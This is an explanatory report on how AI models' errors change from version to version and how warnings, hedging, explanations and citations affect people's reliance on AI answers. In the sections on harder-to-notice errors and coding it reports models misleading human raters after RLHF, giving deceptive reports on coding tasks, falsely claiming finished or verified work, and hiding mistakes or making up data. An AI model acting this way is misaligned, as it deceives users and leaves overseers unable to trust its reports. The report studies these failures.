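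Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions were flawed or had a faulty key. Such agreement was rare, however, and most questions that every model got wrong had a correct key.

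*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen, even if each model failed half of the problems. Any system that picks one of the models' answers could score at most 94.8%, because none of them answered those 17 problems correctly. The 5.2% is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems. The equivalent figure for GPQA's science questions was 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers.

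Mixing models from different families helps less than the correlation between their errors suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true. In one analysis, based on judgments read from the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. In a second analysis, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

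Each model's own error rate matters too. If the models that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time had errors with a correlation of 0.36, both would be wrong on 2.9% of questions. With a correlation of 0.26, both would be wrong on 2.2%. Both figures are more than four times the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Other models may be more useful for catching omissions. Nielsen cites a 2024 study in which the best single model included 88% of the relevant information from American diabetes guidelines, and several models together included 95%. The other models must have included some of what the best one left out.

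### Why an early fall in errors can mislead

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong. Errors in 6% of answers are easy to fix, and each new version halves them. Errors in another 4% of answers are hard to fix, and each new version removes only a tenth of them.

After one version the error rate is 3% + 3.6%, or 6.6%. Someone who sees only the total will see a 34% fall. The last column shows the error rates they would predict if they expected the same percentage fall with each version.

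| New versions | Easy errors | Stubborn errors | True total | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | – |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 6.6% | – |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

After five versions, the true error rate is about twice the forecast, and 93% of the remaining errors are stubborn. The rate would take eleven versions to reach 1.3%. A straight-line forecast like Nielsen's would be even less accurate, because it would subtract 3.4 points each time and predict no errors by the third version, when the true rate is 3.7%.

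The mistake would lead people to check too little. In Lijo's model of an analyst checking briefs, an analyst facing a 2.5% error rate should spend about five and a half minutes on each draft. An analyst who trusted the 1.3% forecast would spend two minutes and let errors through in 1.7% of drafts instead of 0.85%.

These numbers are invented, and a real company might find a method that fixes the stubborn errors all at once, as step-by-step reasoning did for counting letters, which would make the forecast too pessimistic. Either way, the total error rate is a weak basis for a forecast without some knowledge of which errors are left and what developers are doing about them. How errors have changed between real versions has to be measured.

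### New tasks and remaining harm

Better models also lead people to try harder tasks. Nielsen reports that with each new model, the projects of many Y Combinator start-ups went from "not working" to "working". People who adopt such products are using AI for work they wouldn't have given to the previous version.

Users who give a better model more difficult tasks can see a higher error rate, even though the model has improved at everything. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of simple tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and a user gives it nine simple tasks for every difficult one. The user sees errors in 3.8% of the work. The next version halves both rates, so the user starts giving it equal numbers of simple and difficult tasks. Now 5.5% of the work contains errors.

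The user may still be better off with an imperfect model, since it now does difficult work that they would otherwise have to do themselves, perhaps with more mistakes. Nielsen points out that people make mistakes too, citing an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adult primary-care patients in the United States.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less total harm. If the rate halves while people ask three times as many questions, the number of wrong answers rises by half. The remaining errors could also be the more harmful ones, as when a new version corrects nine dates but still gets a drug dose wrong.

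### Whether the surviving errors are harder to notice

In 2023, Bender told O'Brien that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining failures would probably be harder to notice, "because they are more obscure." OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* similarly says that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle, and the people who rate its answers struggle to spot them.

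The errors left in a new version may be harder to spot because developers fix the ones people notice. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and the next version removes 90% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones. Six obvious and 30 subtle errors remain. Subtle errors now make up 83% of the total, up from 40%, so the average error is harder to notice. But there are fewer errors of both kinds, so a user who checks as carefully as before will miss fewer of them.

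Developers can also find errors that people don't notice. A test with an answer key can catch an obscure wrong date as easily as an absurd one, and a program can check code or a mathematical proof. The explanation is more convincing for omissions and advice, where someone has to read the answer and judge it.

More worryingly, training may make wrong answers more persuasive. Developers often train models to produce answers that human raters prefer, and a rater who misses an error may reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people judged answers from models before and after such training. On one set of questions, people's judgments were wrong 42.9% of the time before the training and 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance. For computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training had made the models more convincing without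 making them better at the tasks.

The number of subtle errors can rise if training makes obvious errors convincing instead of removing them. If this happened to 15 of the 60 obvious errors in the example, the next version would have 45 subtle errors instead of 30. *Plausibility as Failure* suggests how this might happen. Its evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a model can increase without getting more facts right.

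hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarizes an article by Jamie Twiss, who thinks coding assistants' errors have shifted from obvious crashes to code that runs but is subtly wrong. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. The test was small and used only one impossible request, so it can't show how common the problem is.

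There is fairly good evidence that training on human approval can make errors harder to notice, but weaker evidence that errors become harder to notice overall with each new version. Researchers could test this by mixing errors from old and new versions of the same model, hiding which version made each one, and counting how many from each version the same readers catch.

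## How errors have changed from one model version to the next

Some errors have almost disappeared in little more than a year. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, 2026).

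Epoch corrected faulty problems between those dates, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Across the four main tiers, 42% of the problems had errors. If the hardest tier had the same share and the early models failed every faulty problem, those models would still have solved only about 9% of the sound ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 83%, so the next version eliminated about six in seven of the remaining failures.

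### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can mark a FrontierMath answer right or wrong without human help. OpenAI trains its models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If a program can do the marking, developers can repeat this millions of times. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists two other tests with clear criteria for success. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. But the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on an especially powerful set of tools, and Forlini reports that the model scored 63% with the standard set.

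Health advice is harder to mark, and progress there has been slower. The table gives scores out of 100 on three versions of HealthBench, adjusted for answer length. The scores come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for its successor. System cards are reports on tests and risks that accompany a new model.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
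|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 25.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

The main HealthBench score rose by less than one point from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI thinks that noise in this test now hides most further progress, so the small rise may be due more to the test than to the models. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. On that test, the score rose by 18.5 points, about a third of the gap between GPT-5's score and a perfect one.

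The adjustment for length also affects the trend. Without it, the main HealthBench score fell from 63.1 for GPT-5 to 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra, while the average answer shrank from about 2,900 characters to 1,760. The shorter answers presumably met fewer of the physicians' criteria. They may have left out only padding, but some could have left out an important warning.

### Accuracy and reliability in AI agents

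An AI agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of unreliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

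Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the model how confident it was after each task. They averaged scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They scored safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

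Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The components of reliability changed by different amounts.

| Property | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Following rules, such as checking a customer's identity | Far fewer violations |
| Coping with tool failures | Little room to improve, since most models already did well |
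| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Same result on repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |

On the GAIA benchmark, confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones less well in some of the newest models than in earlier ones, so it became a poorer guide to which results a user should check.

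To separate consistency from accuracy, the researchers scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another solves every task on 90% of its runs. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64, but most users would be better off with the second. The two would be about equally useful only to someone who needed five correct runs in a row, which the first would deliver 60% of the time and the second 59%. The flat reliability scores therefore mean that the remaining failures are almost as hard to predict as before, not that new agents fail as often as old ones.

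Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

The study covers a narrow range of work, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The researchers connected the models to their tools with one program per benchmark, and another program might give different results. An AI judge decided which actions broke the rules. Where they could, the researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. Faulty tasks can also distort the results, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. When the researchers left these tasks out of τ-bench, most agents looked more predictable.

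Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents still need a separate test of reliability because agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would not need one, since it would be perfectly consistent and could safely be certain of everything.

The objection is stronger for some tasks than this reply suggests. By the researchers' formula, a model with 97.6% accuracy must score at least 0.91 for consistency, no matter how its failures are distributed, while one with 60% accuracy could score as low as 0.04. On mathematics like FrontierMath's, then, models have become accurate enough to make a separate consistency score nearly redundant. To disregard that score for a different kind of task, a user would have to know that the model was nearly as accurate on it.

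### Whether newer models guess more

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared earlier and later models in several families, including OpenAI's GPT models. The earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while the later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience benchmark shows whether this is still true, because it measures accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's failures in which it answered wrongly instead of declining.

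When the test launched in November 2025, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Artificial Analysis found that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, only slightly above zero. That score and its hallucination rate of 48% imply that its accuracy was about a third.

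| Date | Version of the test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original | Claude 4.1 Opus | About a third | 48% | Just under a third |
| September 2026 | Original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| November 2026 | v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

Accuracy roughly doubled between the first two rows, but the hallucination rate also rose by half. Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus because it could answer far more questions correctly, although it guessed more often when it couldn't. If it had declined to answer at the same rate as Opus in those cases, it would have been wrong on about 16% of all the questions instead of 24%. The extra guessing therefore cancelled about half of the fall in wrong answers that the higher accuracy made possible. Fable 5, an earlier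 model in the series, had the same imbalance. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, it ranked first for accuracy in June 2026 and 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

The last row uses v1.1, the harder version of the test. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on it, so Fable 5.2's gain in accuracy is probably larger than the 12 points in the table. The change should affect hallucination rates much less. For example, removing 200 of every 1,000 questions, all of which Fable 5.1 had answered correctly, would have lowered its accuracy from 67% to 59% but left its hallucination rate at 73%, because that rate depends only on the questions a model doesn't get right. The fall to 57% in Fable 5.2 is therefore probably real.

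Comparing two models from the same company is a clearer test of whether Zhou and colleagues' finding still holds. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5 (released publicly as Fable 5, with added safeguards). It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the extra answers were right.

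OpenAI's GPT-5 changed in the same way in 2025. When OpenAI compared the August version with an October version on SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The hallucination rate appears to be the share of all questions answered wrongly, since it and accuracy add up to 95% for the August version and 96% for the October version. The newer version therefore left slightly fewer questions unanswered and got slightly more wrong, though these changes are small.

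Google's models have gone in the opposite direction. On the latest test, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers fewer than 4% of all questions incorrectly, whatever its accuracy. It is also among the strongest models available, unlike the very small LFM3-1.7B, which has a low rate too. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general index, against 65 for Fable 5.2, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Zhou and colleagues' finding still describes some 2026 models but is no longer a general rule. How much a model guesses seems to depend largely on how its developer trains it.

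The wording of a request can also affect how often a model makes up an answer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked about charts but removed the images. GPT-5.1 made up an answer 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time, and 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritised following the instruction over reporting that the image was missing. A company that uses GPT-5.2 to fill in a number field on a form could cause this kind of error without realising it.

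### What "fewer errors" means in system cards

Whether a new model makes fewer errors depends on which older model it replaces. AIgazine described GPT-5.2's roughly 30% to 40% reduction in hallucinations as one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 series. It gives these figures for ChatGPT-style conversations, with an AI grader checking the answers against the web.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
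|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. OpenAI was more modest in comparing GPT-5.2 with its predecessors, calling it "on par with (or slightly better)." With web browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance.

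OpenAI's 2026 cards use a different test, so their results can't be added to this table. The company takes conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error and checks how newer models respond. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

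Choosing conversations this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong every time, and 60 of those questions are the same. If the test contains only the 100 questions the old model gets wrong, the new model makes 60 errors, 40% fewer, even though the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000. The test leaves out the 40 questions that only the new model gets wrong. OpenAI's sample draws on several earlier models, which probably reduces this bias without removing it.

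The test counts any factual error in a new response, but it uses only conversations in which a user noticed and reported a mistake. If someone believed a wrong dose and never reported it, that conversation would not be in the sample. A large improvement on this test is therefore stronger evidence of progress on the kinds of questions where users catch errors than on those where errors go unnoticed.

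In conversations where users had reported an error, GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly less likely than GPT-5.5 to repeat that error, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. In some of these conversations, it presumably corrected the reported error but made a new one.

The published size of an improvement can change within hours. Forlini found that OpenAI's announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, then the original figures again. Both pairs show a large improvement, with a fall of 66% in the first and 79% in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup. A difference that size is small for a score of 80%, but it could double or halve an error rate of 4%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card didn't give the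 number of questions in the test.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index. But on the day of its release, 极客公园 reported that developers found it unstable and more prone to hallucination. First impressions like these are weak evidence about an error rate, though they may reveal problems that a benchmark doesn't cover.

### Whether coding errors have become harder to see

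Jamie Twiss's small test suggested that coding assistants' errors had shifted from obvious crashes to code that runs but gives the wrong result. To confirm this, researchers would need to give old and new models the same tasks and count both kinds of failure. System cards instead measure whether a model describes its work honestly. This is related because a programmer who reads that all the tests passed has less reason to look for an error.

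| New model | Older model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Deceptive responses on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% to 25.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Dishonest summaries of code were at 4.6%, against 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | False claims of finished work fell by about 30% in simulated ChatGPT use |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Misleading reports on coding tasks were a quarter as common |
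| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reports were more likely to omit known obstacles |

The Claude figures come from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), and the last row comes from OpenAI's summary of its own tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Developers also chose many of the tasks to provoke dishonesty, which makes the rates far higher than in ordinary use. In normal ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that deceptive responses fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, while the rate on impossible coding tasks rose.

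The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 looks the most impressive, but Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line, so some of the difference may come from the type of model rather than its age. Part of the rise for GPT-5.2 came from tasks that didn't match the existing code. In those cases the model tended to write a whole new program, which OpenAI considers a good-faith attempt rather than a false claim of success.

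OpenAI describes how GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft of internal research to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. Its script had been given the expected answer. The false statement was discovered only when someone challenged it. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). These cases show that advanced models still make silent errors, but more disclosures could also mean that the company is looking harder for them.

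Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests offer some further support for Twiss. Most agents coped well when a tool returned an error message, which is easy to detect. But the most common rule violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which produces no error message. The newest models broke fewer rules overall, though, and older ones made the same kind of mistake, so the results show that hard-to-notice errors persist, but not that they have replaced obvious ones.

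### How the five assumptions hold up

Assuming that error rates will keep falling at their past pace works best for tasks that a program can mark. On other tasks, models have usually improved over a year or more, but unevenly. GPT-5.1, for example, followed GPT-5 in late 2025 and made more factual errors. A forecast of improvement in health advice based on progress on FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, would have been far too optimistic.

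The errors that remain in a newer model can differ in kind from the earlier ones, rather than just being fewer. When Fable 5.1 failed to answer a question correctly on AA-Omniscience, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have made new mistakes while correcting old ones.

Errors are closer to independent for agents than for multiple-choice questions, where different models often choose the same wrong option. Agents' results vary so much between runs that a second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding where the first failed. The user still has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and on the GAIA benchmark, agents' confidence has not become a better guide to that.

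These comparisons don't measure whether people keep giving AI the same tasks, because researchers choose the tasks. But Artificial Analysis made its test harder once models could reliably answer the easy questions, and users have similar reasons to move on to harder tasks.

Some evidence supports the assumption that fewer errors mean less harm. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, newer agents broke fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. For factual answers, the benefit also depends on how users respond. If the analyst in Lijo's example used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, and 5.8% of drafts had an error instead of 7.3%, the best checking time would fall only from about 10.8 minutes to 9.6. An analyst who stopped checking because of the headline about a 40% improvement would let through nearly seven times as many errors as one who checked for 9.6 minutes.

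## Telling users what may be wrong

An "AI can make mistakes" notice under the paracetamol answer applies equally to all ten statements, so it doesn't help the reader find the false one. A note beside the daily limit, such as "check this against the leaflet", would help the reader find it.

Either kind of message can also do harm if it makes people doubt right answers. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a warning makes people accept 60% of its answers, right or wrong, instead of 80%. They will accept six wrong answers instead of eight, but only 54 right ones instead of 72. A good message makes people accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before.

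### General notices

In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's message box was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google's Gemini app had a similar one. Users can learn from ChatGPT's line that some answers are wrong and that checking matters more when more depends on the answer. This is sound advice, and it agrees with Lijo's checking model. But the line would be equally true of a model that was wrong 40% of the time and one that was wrong 0.1% of the time. It also doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong or how to check them.

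Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested notices about AI error in three experiments. Participants played clinicians who judged whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. An invented AI suggested a label for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of cells. In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither statement. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, some read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

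| Experiment | Message | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 5% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 3% |

The last column covers images with the opposite mix of cells, on which the AI was right. The messages hardly changed how people treated right advice. Their effect on the acceptance of wrong advice is much less certain. The general warning nearly halved acceptance in the second experiment but made no clear difference in the third, which used the same wording and almost the same procedure. Across the two experiments combined, acceptance of wrong advice was 24% with the warning and 32% without it.

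In the third experiment, a group without AI misjudged only 4% of the images that the AI got wrong. So even with a warning, the AI led people into many mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Anyone who looked carefully at the image could have seen these mistakes.

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the only clear difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the images with AI advice. Students who had seen no figure made the best estimate of the AI's error rate afterwards (22%, when the true rate was 17%), yet they accepted the most wrong advice. Knowing a tool's approximate error rate evidently isn't enough to recognise its errors.

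A notice might instead encourage people to look things up. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed AI answers about the 2024 European elections to 1,417 Germans and asked which they would verify. The researchers varied the disclaimers, the cited sources, the topic and whether the answer was true. Disclaimers didn't clearly make people more likely to choose an answer to verify. People mostly wanted to check answers they already doubted, so they would probably miss a plausible error. The study measured intentions, and people may check even less in practice.

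#### Disappearing medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tracked how often models from 2022 to 2025 stated that they weren't qualified to give medical advice. These disclaimers became less common over the period, and only about 1% of the 2025 outputs had one. The study used 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, according to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*.

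Advice to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer on its own in the study. If a chatbot told someone who had taken twelve paracetamol tablets to go to hospital immediately, the answer would count as having no disclaimer, although this advice is far more useful than "I am not a doctor." The decline shows that general notices have nearly vanished from the answers, but not that specific safety advice has. Losing the notices could still matter to someone who doesn't realise that no clinician has seen the answer.

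### Putting confidence into words

A model can also hedge a single answer with a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". Whether this helps depends on which answers it hedges. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and readers accept 80% of its plain answers but only 40% of its hedged ones.

| Answers the model hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
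| All | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 8 right and 12 wrong | 61 of 80 (76%) | 11 of 20 (56%) |

Hedging everything, like a general warning, makes people reject right and wrong answers alike. In the last row, the hedges are mostly on wrong answers, so acceptance drops by 24 points for wrong answers and only four for right ones.

Readers also have to interpret hedges as the model's developer intended, and whether they do varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in English and their other language, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They never saw the AI's answer, so the experiment isolates the effect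 of the wording but can't show whether people accepted more right answers than wrong ones.

The researchers separately had GPT-4o answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions and add a phrase that expressed its confidence.

| Language | Strongly confident openings people relied on | GPT-4o's strongly confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% |
| French | 55% | 16% |
| German | 62% | 15% |
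| Japanese | 79% | 15% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak. But the bilingual participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers often hedge out of politeness or habit. A developer who translated an English hedge would therefore give Japanese readers a weaker warning.

Rathi and colleagues estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer in 11.7% of GPT-4o's strongly confident Japanese replies, compared with 7.5% in English. They multiplied reliance rates from geography questions by error rates from a different test. The estimates also leave out hedged replies, so they don't show that Japanese speakers accept more errors overall.

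Rathi and colleagues also note that models rarely express confidence unless asked, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Readers can therefore believe the false limit in the paracetamol answer without a word like "definitely". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may more often hedge the answers that need it, but how people read hedges has probably changed less.

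### Explanations

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false with a certainty percentage, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The AI was right on half the claims. Some participants also read the reasons for its verdict, and others read the reasons for its uncertainty, such as a conflict between two documents.

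| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The researchers had expected reasons for uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. People who were shown them used slightly fewer of the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The certainty percentage had a much clearer effect, with people using 63% of the verdicts marked above 50% and 47% of those marked lower. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so the percentage didn't help people decide which verdicts to use.

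Explanations seemed more useful in radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct.

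| Format | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did reject wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list of five, but only about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept right diagnoses.

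The AI's own accuracy also differed by format. It was right on 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it had no clear advantage on cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. The list of five is a useful warning for designers who might see showing alternatives as a good way to express doubt.

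### Citations and verification tools

A citation is most useful when it makes checking faster. If the false paracetamol limit came with a link to the dosage section of the official leaflet, a reader could find the error in seconds. If the link went to a pharmacy's home page, they would have to search for the correct limit. In Lijo's model, faster checking also means fewer errors go unnoticed.

People are much more likely to look at evidence when it is right in front of them. Warren and colleagues put two documents beside each verdict, which participants could open with a click. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies the researchers cite, 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside websites. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Warren's participants had a fact-checking task and up to five minutes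 per claim.

Among people given a written explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one, so the explanations partly replaced the evidence. Warren and colleagues believe that access to evidence helped people judge the AI. This is plausible, since people used its right verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones. But every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped.

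Citations can also reassure people who never open them. *Just Checking* (2025) describes research by Li and Aral in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers had references, even if the references were wrong or invented. In Knor and colleagues' experiment, cited sources didn't make people more likely to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Checking less is reasonable if the source supports the claim, but in Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews, more than half of the answers were correct but contained a claim that the linked passages didn't support.

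Warren and colleagues mention another study in which answers with sources led to less over-reliance, although people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers in that study had checked that the sources were accurate, which nobody does for an ordinary chatbot answer. Even perfect links can't reveal what an answer leaves out, such as a warning about cold remedies.

A developer could also add a button that checks the answer. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant's style was either chatty or plain. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click it, and the rest had none of these.

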